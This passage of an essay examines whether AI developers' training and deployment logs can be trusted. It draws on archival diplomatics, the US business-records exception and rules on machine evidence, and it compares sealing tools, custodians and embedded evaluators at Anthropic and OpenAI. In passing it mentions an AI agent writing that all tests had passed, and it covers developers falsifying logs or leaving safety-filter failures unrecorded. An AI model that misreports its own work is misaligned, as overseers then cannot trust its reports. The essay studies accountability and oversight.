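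Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files, but they list attacks that it would miss. If a developer uploads a poisoned dataset in the correct format, the platform will fingerprint and sign it. The prototype signs everything with one pair of keys, so anyone who stole the private key could produce false inventories for any model.

### A sealed log for agents

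*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) applies the same methods to deployment logs. The system collects an agent's model calls, tool calls and other actions into one package per run. It signs the package, obtains an RFC 3161 time stamp from an outside authority, and adds the package to a Merkle tree. Independent witnesses can countersign the tree's root, which prevents the operator from showing different histories to different auditors.

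In tests, the software rejected packages in which somebody had changed a field, removed the seal or altered the time stamp. Packages averaged 76 kilobytes. Over 100 paired runs, the median run was 1.8% faster with recording than without it, so any delay from recording was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The agents used a small model on a machine without a graphics processor, and their slow responses may have hidden some of that delay.

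NovaFabric also searches each package for passwords and similar secrets, removes them, and signs a statement of what it removed and where. After repairs to its search rules, it removed all 14 types of planted credential and left all nine harmless lookalikes intact. An earlier set of rules had destroyed three of the nine on every run. The signed statement proves that the software reported those removals, but not that the package is free of other secrets or that an investigator can still work out what happened from the redacted version.

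### What a seal proves

According to Brömme, depositing a file's fingerprint shows that the file existed in a particular form by a certain time and makes any later change detectable, but it doesn't show who wrote the file, whether they had permission or whether the contents are true. Seyedkazemi Ardebili writes that anyone who holds NovaFabric's signing key can seal a false package, and no later check will detect it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that every seal stays valid even if nobody logged an action.

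Sealing records promptly makes some lies harder, which slightly qualifies Duranti's argument that seals add nothing to reliability. If a developer deposits a chain value every minute, anyone who wants to falsify an entry has to do it within that minute, when they may not yet know that the run will end up near a legal threshold or that a user will sue. But frequent deposits offer little protection against a company that planned the deception beforehand and wrote it into the logging code.

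The table compares what these tools automate with what diplomatics requires.

| Diplomatic requirement | What the tools automate | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Detecting any change to the bits since sealing | Judge whether a converted or redacted copy has the same message |
| Dates | Proving the latest time at which the file could have been written | Establish when the event happened and who received the record when |
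| Author | Identifying the key that signed | Show that the signer had the authority and knowledge to issue the record |
| Archival bond | Fixing the order of entries and tying claims to a model file | Identify the activity or decision to which each entry belongs |
| Documentary form | Rejecting entries that lack a required field | Choose the fields and check that the contents make sense |
| Authentication | Producing and checking signatures | Decide who may vouch for which records |

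A hash chain and an archival bond both connect a record to its neighbours, but InterPARES defines the bond by the purpose that records share, whereas the chain follows the order in which they were logged. In a busy deployment log, the chain may therefore connect an entry about a student's essay to one about a bank's spreadsheet, while the other entries from the student's session are thousands of lines away.

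Kainan and Hershman's design comes closer to a real archival bond. When an AI agent helps to change a program's code, a signed statement identifies the change and lists the fingerprints of all the sessions that contributed to it. The statement must also name an accountable owner, but naming human reviewers is optional. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but report no results from using them. Even in a working system, the owner field would prove only that somebody had entered a name, not that the owner understood the change.

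NovaFabric's approval feature resembles the second signature in the specimen record of a training run. One key must sign a proposal and a different key must sign the approval. An auditor can verify that the keys differ, but one person may hold both. To establish that two competent people made the decision, the auditor would have to find out who controlled each key and what authority they had at the time.

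## The ordinary course of business

A seal can show that nobody has changed a log entry since a certain time, but the developer may have written something false before sealing it. Archivists and courts have an older reason for believing the records an organisation keeps about itself, which is that the organisation uses them. A shopkeeper who falsifies the shop's accounts soon can't tell which customers owe money. Applied to AI developers, the argument goes like this:

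1. An organisation that relies on a record in its daily work needs the record to be right.
2. It therefore has a reason to make the record carefully and leave it alone, so outsiders can presume the record genuine until somebody gives them a reason for doubt.
3. AI developers rely on their logs in their daily work.
4. Outsiders can therefore presume that developers' logs are genuine.

Electronic records depend on this argument more than paper ones do. According to InterPARES, a record that still exists exactly as its creator made it is authentic for that reason alone. A record that has changed counts as authentic because its creator still relies on it, and InterPARES put virtually all electronic records in this second group. A log whose fingerprint matches one deposited with an outsider arguably belongs in the first group. Its integrity then no longer depends on the developer's reliance on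 it, although the truth of its contents may.

### How far daily use vouches for a log

Developers rely on some of their logs. The example run uses 240,000 chip-hours a day, which would cost $480,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Engineers therefore watch the loss closely and would soon investigate a log full of nonsensical values. To resume after a crash, the training program needs a correct record of how far it had got through the data.

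But people only need a record to be as accurate as their work requires. Engineers often check utilisation to see whether a change to the code has made training faster. A counter that always reads two percentage points low is adequate for this, because the error cancels out when they compare one day with the next. In the example run, the same error put the compute account on the wrong side of the EU's threshold, and daily work would not have exposed it.

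Daily use also protects only the copy that people use. A company that needs true figures can keep them and give outsiders a different set, as businesses with two sets of books do. The presumption therefore covers the log that engineers use, but an export prepared for an inspector needs separate evidence that it is trustworthy. The inspector could ask an engineer to open that log on the spot, then compare a few dozen of its values with the export.

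Engineers also rely on a log less over time. They use a training-run log constantly for three months and then hardly open it, while a copyright claim over the training data may arrive two years later. Their use of the log during the run is a reason to believe the entries were right when the program wrote them. It is a much weaker reason to believe nobody has edited them since, because an edit would no longer disrupt anyone's work. A fingerprint deposited at the end of the run can show whether the log has changed since then.

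### The business-records exception

Common-law courts use a version of the same argument. The Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended to December 2024, define hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. US courts normally exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement. Business records are an exception. *§ 33.10 Business Records*, a section of an evidence textbook, traces this exception to the common law's "shop book" rule.

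Under the old law, a party had to call everyone who had gathered, passed on or written down the information, or explain why they were missing. The drafters' note to the modern rule, which the U.S. Code (2013) reprints, calls this requirement "burdensome and crippling". Congress adopted a simpler rule for federal courts in 1936.

Duranti summarises the exception in three conditions. An organisation must produce the document in the usual and ordinary course of business, it must do so at or near the time of the facts, and the person who makes the document must have a duty to do so and know the procedure. "Business" includes any institution or profession, whether or not it seeks a profit, so a non-profit AI laboratory would count as one.

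The current federal version is Rule 803(6). Suppose that one night during a run, an engineer notes that the loss jumped at 03:10 and that the team went back to an earlier checkpoint. To use this note in its own favour, the developer must show that:

- somebody with knowledge of the event made the note, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time
- the developer kept the note in the course of a regularly conducted activity
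- making such notes was a regular practice of that activity

The custodian of the records or another qualified witness can testify to all this, or the developer can supply a written certificate. The court then admits the note unless the opponent shows that the source of the information or the method of preparation indicates that the note is untrustworthy. The burden is therefore on the opponent, who has probably never seen the logging system at work.

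The drafters' note gives four reasons for trusting business records: systematic checking, the habits of precision that come from regular work, the business's own experience of relying on the records, and an employee's duty to be accurate. Reliance is only one of these reasons, and the one about habits of precision applies poorly to software. A logging program is far more regular than any clerk, but it does not become more precise with practice, so a miscalibrated counter repeats the same error in every entry.

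Everyone who supplies information must also be acting in the regular course of the business. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), a New York court excluded a police report that contained information from a bystander. The bystander, unlike the officer, had no duty to be accurate, and careful copying could not make up for that. Deployment logs contain many statements from people in the bystander's position. If a user tells a chatbot that they are a 35-year-old nurse, the log is reliable evidence that the user typed those words, but poor evidence of the user's age or job.

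The exception matters mainly when the developer offers its own records. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a statement by a party's employee about a matter within the scope of the job is not hearsay when the other side offers it against that party. An injured user could therefore use the engineer's note against the developer without meeting the conditions above.

None of this binds a regulator in Brussels or a treaty partner. Duranti notes that civil-law systems do not treat records as hearsay and admit them once someone has proved them authentic. Outside American courtrooms, the exception is useful as a list of reasons to trust records, and judges have applied those reasons to many kinds of record.

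### Entries that no person wrote

The engineer's note is clearly a person's statement. The 02:11 line from an earlier section is harder to classify, because serving software recorded the blocked answer while no employee was watching. Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts, so a line that a program wrote may not be a statement, in which case it can't be hearsay.

Duranti draws on a distinction from digital forensics, the examination of digital evidence for legal purposes, between computer-stored and computer-generated records. Computer-stored records, such as emails and chat messages, are human writings in electronic form, and they need the business-records exception. Computer-generated records are the output of a program working without direct human involvement. A third group mixes the two, as when a person types numbers into a spreadsheet and the software calculates the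 result.

One deployment log entry can contain computer-stored, computer-generated and mixed data. The user's question is computer-stored, and the time and the filter code are computer-generated. A running total of the customer's spending may combine the program's token count with a price an employee entered.

Duranti explains that for a computer-generated record, a court asks whether the program was working properly, rather than whether a person's statement was truthful and accurate. If no witness knows the record well enough to vouch for it, a programmer can testify that the system gives accurate results when people operate it properly, and that they did so on this occasion.

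Duranti calls the program's proper functioning "a question of authenticity", which is awkward in diplomatics because a record can be authentic but inaccurate, as the example run's compute account is, given its faulty utilisation counter. The same confusion exists in American law. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate evidence by describing a process and showing that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on how federal courts applied the rule between 2020 and 2026, discusses the complaint that the rule's wording conflates authentication with reliability. It also reports a warning, from an October 2025 memo for the federal rules committee, that abolishing the rule could cause problems for simple machine-generated evidence.

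American courts have a list of questions for judging scientific evidence, from the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the court allowed judges to apply them to technical evidence as well. For the utilisation counter, they would come out roughly as follows:

- **Testing.** Has anyone tested the counter, and could anyone tamper with it? A file of monthly calibration results would help to answer this.
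- **Outside review.** Has anyone outside the company examined the method? Outsiders can read the code of an open framework such as PyTorch, but usually not a developer's in-house additions.
- **Error rate.** How wrong is the counter likely to be?
- **Acceptance.** Do other specialists measure utilisation this way?

Duranti reports that legal and forensic experts generally agree that open-source software is best for producing evidence, because anyone can test it. A frontier developer is unlikely to publish its whole training system, but it could publish the small part that counts operations and writes the log.

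### Whether programmers speak through their software

Some lawyers argue that a program's output does contain a human statement. Duranti quotes George Paul, whose *Foundations of Digital Evidence* appeared in 2008, as arguing that "a human programmer told the computer what to say under certain circumstances". On this view, the programmer is the true maker of the statement and is even further from the courtroom than an ordinary absent witness, so courts should treat the output as hearsay. Other critics object that courts that treat computer output like scientific evidence look at what the source can do and ignore what anyone intended. These critics also think the approach reduces the output from proof of a fact to an illustration of it.

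The engineers who designed the 02:11 line decided what each code means, and Duranti and Thibodeau's "de facto writers" fit Paul's account well. But none of the engineers knew anything about what happened at 02:11, so a lawyer could not find out by cross-examining them whether the filter had really blocked that answer. The lawyer would do better to test the filter.

Paul's view is most useful when the developer is dishonest. An executive might have the logging code changed to skip every job with a particular tag. The program would then work as its designers intended, and an expert who compared it with its specification would find no fault. Because the deception is in the design, an outsider has to ask who requested the change, who approved it and why. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its logs should preserve the dated history of the logging code and the names of those who approved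 each change.

Text that a language model writes fits neither approach. No programmer told the agent to write that all tests had passed. It is also unclear what "working properly" means for a model that sometimes makes false claims in normal operation. An outsider can ignore the agent's sentence and check whether the test program ran by looking for its output.

### Certificates and the stalled rule on AI evidence

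Two additions to the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 2017, let a written certificate replace a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records from "an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result". *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that the new rules combine the older test for processes with the certificates that businesses already used for their records. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. A qualified person certifies that the copy is identical to its source, usually after comparing their hash values. Under both rules, the other side must receive notice so that it can object.

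A developer could use both to bring a scheduler log into court. One of its engineers could certify that the scheduler counts chip-hours accurately, and a forensic technician could certify that the exhibit matches the file on the server. If somebody had edited that file a year earlier, the exhibit would still match it. The certificates save time when nobody seriously disputes the log, but they do little to reassure an outsider who suspects the developer.

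They also leave open whether a machine's conclusion should be believed. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability. The committee was worried about cases such as a face-recognition match presented by a technician who ran the system but does not know how it works. A human expert who gave the same opinion would have to show that it rested on sufficient data and reliable methods. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to the machine's output.

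The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether courts should ever admit AI evidence without an expert. On May 7, 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, and redrafted it. The new text covers only "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. It usually requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

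Rule 707 is still a draft. The committee said the new text would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

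The draft would probably not apply to most log entries. A scheduler's count of chip-hours, for example, does not need an expert's opinion. But a safety classifier's verdict that a conversation was about building weapons might well need one, and so might an AI-written summary of ten million log entries. The draft note suggests that judges consider what records the AI system keeps, what gets deleted, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A developer with poor logs could therefore have trouble using its own AI's conclusions in court.

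### Railroading and litigating

*Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) shows what falls outside the ordinary course of business. After a collision at a level crossing, the train's driver made a report of the accident, but he died before the trial. The railway's trustees offered the report in their own defence. The Supreme Court upheld its exclusion because the report was not part of the systematic conduct of the business, and the drafters' note describes its purpose as "litigating, not railroading".

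Judges disagreed about the reason. The appeal court called the driver's statement "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". Judge Clark objected in dissent that hardly any grocer's account book would pass such a test, since a grocer gains by recording that customers owe more. The drafters of the modern rule sided partly with Clark. They observed that courts had not traditionally excluded records for being self-serving, and thought routine mattered because people doing routine work have a motive to be accurate.

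By this reasoning, an outsider can't dismiss a log just because it favours the developer. It is more useful to ask what prompted somebody to make the record and who would have suffered if it had been wrong. The table applies these two questions to six records.

| Record | Why it exists | Who would notice an error | Least trustworthy part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | To assign chips to jobs | Teams whose jobs fail to run, or who pay for their share of the chips | The label for a job's purpose |
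| Loss curve | To decide whether to continue, adjust or restart a run | Engineers, within hours if the error is large | Small, constant errors |
| Token counts for billing | To charge customers | Customers if the count is too high, the finance team if it is too low | Free and internal use, for which nobody gets a bill |
| Safety-exception log | To record when a safety filter fails or somebody switches it off | Possibly nobody | Missing entries |
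| Compute total for a threshold filing | To tell a regulator whether a run crossed a legal limit | A regulator, if it checks | The total, and the choices behind it |
| Incident report | To fix a fault, and often to explain it to outsiders | Engineers for the technical details, opponents for the rest | Statements about cause and blame |

Billing counts have the best support of the six, even though money depends on them, because customers would object to an overcount and the developer to an undercount. The scheduler log has some of the same protection if the developer charges its teams for chips. A team would dispute a charge for hours it had not used, although it might not report an undercount.

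Like the driver's report, the **compute total** is prepared for an outside reader with power over the company. The scheduler entries behind it are routine, but the total also depends on which jobs employees count and which utilisation figure they use, and they make those choices knowing where the threshold lies. The drafters' note mentions a similar case, *Hartzog v. United States* (1954), in which a tax official prepared worksheets for a prosecution and then died. The appeal court held that the trial judge should not have admitted the worksheets. A regulator that receives a compute total should treat it as the company's argument and ask for the scheduler entries to recalculate it.

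A developer can make the total somewhat more routine. If the finance team calculates compute for every run each month, using one fixed method, to decide how to divide the budget, the total exists before anyone prepares a filing. The developer would then need to explain any difference between the figure in the filing and the monthly one.

An **incident report** may be a routine business record or a document prepared for litigation. Many software companies write a review after every serious fault so that engineers can prevent a repeat, and such a review serves the running of the business, as *Palmer* requires. Charles McCormick, a leading scholar of evidence, thought that even accident reports were routine enough to admit. But a review becomes a document for litigation once lawyers edit it, or if the company writes it after somebody has threatened to sue. The first version, written by the engineer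 on duty before anyone knew how serious the consequences were, deserves the most weight.

A legal duty to report complicates this. The drafters' note cites two federal decisions from the 1960s that accepted accident reports because a statute required them, which meant they had not been written for the later lawsuit. This reasoning would help a court in a case between a developer and an injured user if the developer had first reported the incident to a regulator, as the law required. It would help the regulator much less, because the company wanted its report to satisfy the regulator.

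It also matters who is relying on the report. The drafters' note describes medical evaluations of people suing over an injury. One court excluded an evaluation offered by the party that had commissioned it, while another admitted one offered by the opposing party. Similarly, if a developer admits in an incident report that an engineer switched off a safety filter, an outsider can give that admission more weight than a paragraph explaining why the fault was unforeseeable.

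### Entries that nobody consults

A developer relies on a log only for its own purposes, which may have little to do with an outsider's questions. If the training program records false loss values, engineers will make bad decisions and may waste weeks of computing. If the serving software fails to record that a safety filter timed out, customers still get their answers and the company still gets paid. That entry could be missing for a year without harming anyone's work, even though it is the one a regulator or an injured user would most want to see.

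OpenAI's lost audit entries fit this objection, since the company heard about the gap from customers. This is only one case, and it concerned administrative events rather than safety. But it suggests that even in a system that otherwise works well, missing entries go unnoticed unless somebody uses the log.

The presumption can be defended for faults that affect every entry, such as a stopped clock or a failed disk. If the loss values and the safety exceptions pass through the same clock, storage and code, engineers who use the loss values every day are also testing the system that records the exceptions. Their use doesn't test for a fault or a deliberate change that affects only the exceptions, and OpenAI's data loss came from a missing setting in one service.

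The presumption should therefore apply to each field of a log separately. An outsider can ask the developer who last acted on a field, what they did, and what would have gone wrong if the value had been false. Many databases can record the searches people run, which would show whether anyone at the company looks at the safety exceptions. If engineers have opened dozens of repair tickets because of these entries, the developer has good evidence that its staff rely on them.

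A developer can also begin to rely on entries that it used to ignore. It could make the software alert an engineer whenever a safety filter fails, or release a new model version only after somebody has reviewed the month's exceptions. Missing entries would then affect people's work, though people might not notice, because they could mistake a month with missing entries for a month with few problems. Laws that require logging do not have this effect by themselves, because a company can store the entries without ever opening them.

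The weakness is most serious when a developer wants to use the absence of a log entry as evidence. Under Rule 803(7), a party may show that a regularly kept record contains no entry for an event to prove that the event did not happen. A developer accused of serving dangerous answers could point out that its log shows no filter failures that night. The company must have regularly recorded matters of that kind, and the opponent can challenge the log's trustworthiness. The inference is fairly safe for loss values, since engineers would soon notice a gap. But if nobody has looked at the safety exceptions for months, one would expect an empty log whether the filter had worked perfectly or the software had stopped recording its failures.

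## Custody: who may keep the records

Engineers stop consulting a training-run log soon after the run ends, and from then on their daily use no longer protects it. Archivists have another reason to trust an old record because they know who has held it at every point since it was made. AI developers have usually held their own logs.

### An unbroken chain

Duranti describes an unbroken chain of responsible and legitimate custody as "an insurance of integrity until proof to the contrary". If documents account for every holder since the record's creation, and each holder was competent and entitled to have it, no outsider had a chance to alter it unobserved. Anyone who still thinks the record is false must produce evidence of tampering. If a training-run log spent two weeks on the personal laptop of an engineer who later resigned, it may be untouched, but custody no longer supports that conclusion,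 and an examiner has to verify the log by other means.

The keeper has to document the chain of custody to show that it is unbroken. Duranti's list of details to record includes the people and offices that handled the record, the office responsible for keeping it, any technical changes, and the time of its transfer to a custodian. It also includes the location of any duplicates outside the system. This last item would be the most useful to an outsider who doubts a deployment log, because they would know where to look for a copy to compare.

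Forensic examiners also document custody, but their chain often starts much later than the archival chain, which starts when the creator makes the record. When police seize a server, they note everyone who handles its disks from that day on. A log can therefore have a complete forensic custody history even if somebody edited it before the seizure. Duranti quotes Erin Kenneally's observation that disputes over computer evidence in American courts have mostly concerned its weight rather than its admissibility. A jury may see the log and then hear the other side challenge how people handled it.

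### The test of a trusted custodian

The test for who may hold records comes from electronic data interchange, in which companies send orders and invoices directly between their computers. If two trading partners disagree about an order, each may prefer its own copy, so they can appoint a third party to keep the records for both. Duranti takes the conditions for this job from a handbook on electronic contracting, and InterPARES adopted almost the same ones for archives. A trusted custodian must demonstrate:

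- that it has no reason to alter the records or to let anyone else alter them
- that it has the knowledge to keep them authentic and to vouch for them

The custodian bears the burden of proving its own neutrality. Duranti borrows the archivist Elizabeth Diamond's comparison of archivists to forensic scientists. Both serve all sides of a case impartially and must not argue for any of them.

### Three requirements without exceptions

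InterPARES set out three "baseline" requirements for a custodian that has taken records over:

1. **B.1, controls.** The custodian maintains unbroken custody, carries out and monitors security procedures, and can reproduce the records without changing their content or any required element of form.
2. **B.2, documentation of copying.** The custodian documents each reproduction and its effects. If it knows that a copy is not fully faithful, it says so where users can easily find the warning.
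3. **B.3, description.** The archive's description of the whole body of records explains the context of their creation and every change since.

A creator can meet the benchmark requirements in part, but a custodian must meet all three baseline requirements before it can attest to any copy. This difference is reasonable because the custodian uses the benchmark requirements to judge another organisation's past conduct from whatever evidence survives, while the baseline requirements cover the custodian's own work.

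The custodian's word matters more for digital records than for paper. Duranti argues that there are no digital originals in the strict sense, because closing a file for the first time destroys the original and each later opening creates a copy. A custodian can therefore offer only authentic copies, and InterPARES calls for documentation to support the custodian's claim that they are authentic.

Under B.1, the custodian also registers the transfer, verifies that the sender had authority to make it, and checks that the records match those in the agreement. Suppose a developer agrees to hand over 720 hourly files from a 30-day run and only 716 arrive. A custodian would ask about the missing four before accepting the deposit, while a storage company would store the files it received.

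The description in B.3 attests to a collection of records and the relationships among them, whereas a certificate of authenticity attests to a single record. A certificate could confirm that one compute account is genuine, but a regulator would need the description to learn that the run continued from a checkpoint of an earlier run, which used chip-hours of its own.

### What moves at transfer

According to Duranti, the creator of records always remains responsible for their reliability. When the records are transferred to a custodian, the custodian becomes responsible for their authenticity, and also for their accuracy, because data can become corrupted in transmission or conversion.

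Suppose the developer hands over the example run's compute account with a FLOP total that is too low. The custodian must keep the wrong figure, since correcting it would be tampering, and the developer remains responsible for it. If the custodian's software later garbles the figure during a conversion, the custodian is responsible. But if an executive had forty jobs removed from the log before the transfer, the custodian will preserve the shortened log and truthfully attest that nothing has changed since it arrived.

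Custody protects records better the earlier it begins. InterPARES wrote the baseline requirements for inactive records, which may be years old when an archive receives them. A developer could instead send each hourly log file to the custodian as soon as the software closes it, which would leave an hour for tampering rather than years. The developer would still need a working copy, so the developer and custodian should agree at the start that the custodian's copy prevails if the two copies differ.

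### The developer as keeper

A developer that keeps its own logs easily passes the second half of the test, because nobody else knows the file formats as well or has the code that loads old checkpoints. Its custody may also be unbroken, but unbroken custody only rules out tampering by outsiders.

Whether a developer is neutral enough to keep a record depends on the record, since a company has more to gain from falsifying a compute total near a legal threshold than the loss values of a finished run. Its motives can also change while it holds the record, for example if somebody sues over the training data. A keeper has to be neutral in future disputes too, and the developer is likely to be a party to most of them.

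### Other possible keepers

An outsider comparing the alternatives must also consider who could see the records, whether trade secrets and users' conversations would stay private, and how much the arrangement would cost. The judgements in the table apply to a log that could be used against the developer.

| Keeper | Neutrality | Skill | Outsiders' access | Confidentiality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
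| Developer | None | High | On the developer's terms | Full | Already paid |
| Internal records office | Independent of engineers but not of executives | High with trained staff | On the developer's terms | Full | A few salaries |
| Cloud provider | Doubtful if it has invested in the developer | High for storage, low for checking records | By the developer's consent or legal order | Good | Low |
| Escrow agent | Good if both sides appoint and pay it | Good for storage, variable for checking | On conditions agreed beforehand | Good if the deposit is encrypted | Moderate |
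| Regulator | Doubtful if it also brings cases | Variable | Direct for the regulator, limited for others | Weaker, as a target for hackers and disclosure requests | High, and public |
| Embedded evaluator | Partial, since the developer grants its access | High for AI, unproven for preservation | Through its reports | Good, at the price of redactions | High in expert time |
| Holder of hashes only | Matters little if there are several | Little needed | Only if the developer produces the file | Almost complete | Negligible |

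An **internal records office** is the cheapest improvement. In Duranti's model of a trusted record-keeping system, typically only the records officer can classify, transfer or destroy records. A register gives every record a number and keeps that number after the record is deleted, as evidence that the record existed and was properly deleted. An engineer who wanted to destroy an embarrassing file would need the officer's help and would leave a trace in the register. An executive who can dismiss the officer could destroy records more easily, but the developer could reduce this risk by having the officer report to the board.

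**Cloud providers** offer strong technical protection. Amazon's storage service, for example, has a setting that prevents anyone, even the account's chief administrator, from overwriting or deleting a file before a chosen date. The customer can still close the account or, if it encrypted the files itself, destroy the key and leave the provider with unreadable data. The largest providers have also invested in AI developers, Amazon and Google in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. An investor stands to lose money if a log shows that the developer broke the law, so these providers can hardly demonstrate that they have no interest in the log's contents.

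An **escrow agent** holds something for two parties and releases it on conditions they have agreed. Software customers use such agents to get a supplier's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. A developer and a regulator could deposit logs in the same way, for release on a court's order or after a serious incident. Encryption would prevent the agent from reading the logs, but also from checking, as B.1 requires, that the deposit contains what the developer promised. The regulator could instead inspect a sample before the developer seals the deposit. The parties could then split the key into three shares, held by the developer, the agent and the regulator, so that any two could open the files and no single party could make them unreadable.

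Storing the checkpoints costs little compared with training the model. The example model has 300 billion weights, which take up 600 gigabytes at two bytes each, so one checkpoint a day for 30 days comes to 18 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, keeping these for ten years would cost $43,200, about 0.3% of the $14.4 million that the run's chip-hours cost at $2 each. Theft is a greater difficulty, because anyone who steals a checkpoint has stolen the model. It would be safer for an outside keeper to hold the logs and the checkpoints' fingerprints, but not the checkpoints themselves.

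A regulator has the authority to demand records and no financial interest in the company. But if it prosecutes the developer, it becomes one side of the case and might take less care of a log that helped the defence. A separate public archive would be closer to Diamond's forensic scientist. Two states that had agreed to limit training runs would have a harder problem, since neither would accept the other's regulator as neutral. They would need a third party to keep the records, or each would have to hold evidence the other could not change.

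A **deposit of hashes alone** supplies evidence of that kind. The holder receives a hash of each closed file, or the latest value of a hash chain, and learns practically nothing about the contents. The holder could lose the hash or lie about when it arrived, so the developer should send the same hash to several holders. But none of them is a custodian in InterPARES's sense, because they hold no records. If the developer deletes the log, the hash shows only that some file existed, so a regulator would need a rule that penalises a developer for failing to produce the matching file.

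### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, and gave compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. Much of the content of compute accounts and training-run logs fits that description. Instead of publishing such material, Anthropic wants evaluators to examine it and publish reasoned conclusions.

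Six METR employees have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace and can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

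OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI dated November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Depending on the needs of each evaluation, their access can include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and discussions with staff (OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR's first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can sample the run's checkpoints, transcripts and records of monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

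Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI and may publicly explain what limited their work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Such an attestation resembles authentication in diplomatics, because it makes the company answerable for what its employee said. OpenAI can choose which statements to attest to, although Apollo can report a refusal.

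Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks to examine selected alignment tests, transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and a few models. They work on site with devices OpenAI provides. OpenAI approves the staff, decides any requests for further access, sees the report before release and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

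OpenAI can also ask for time before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems that assessors find. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the growing value of outside opinions, but reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what the company had promised.

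Under these terms, the evaluators view records on the companies' premises or equipment, and the logs stay in the companies' systems. An evaluator can later testify about a log they have read, but if it has a million entries, their testimony will be only as reliable as their notes.

METR's work at Anthropic has already shown the drawback of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions. A British parliamentary committee then asked for the missing material. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers.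 White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

A neutral custodian could have helped here without showing the committee anything. If it had held a sealed copy of the evidence, the committee would at least have known that the same material would still exist when its secrets had lost their value. A simpler step would be to let evaluators keep a cryptographic hash of every file they relied on. The hashes would reveal almost nothing to a competitor, and a court that later obtained the files could use the hashes to confirm that METR had seen the same ones.

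Evaluators might fail the custodian test even if developers let them keep the records. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and contrasts this with the independence the law requires of accountants. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but the custodian test requires a demonstrated absence of motive. Even an evaluator with no social ties has some reason to avoid offending a company that controls its access.

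It is also uncertain whether an evaluator could guard a developer's logs for ten years, since expertise in testing AI models does not include expertise in keeping records secure. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. The May attempt failed, and METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that held several companies' logs would attract more capable attackers.

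### Whether the records have to move

Some archivists do not think old records should move to a neutral keeper. David Bearman, one of the leaders of the Pittsburgh project, argued in *An Indefensible Bastion* (1991) that archives should not routinely take in electronic records. Keeping such records readable means maintaining many different systems, and the organisations that made them already have the staff and equipment to do this. He proposed that archives leave the records with those organisations, set rules for their care and check that the rules are followed.

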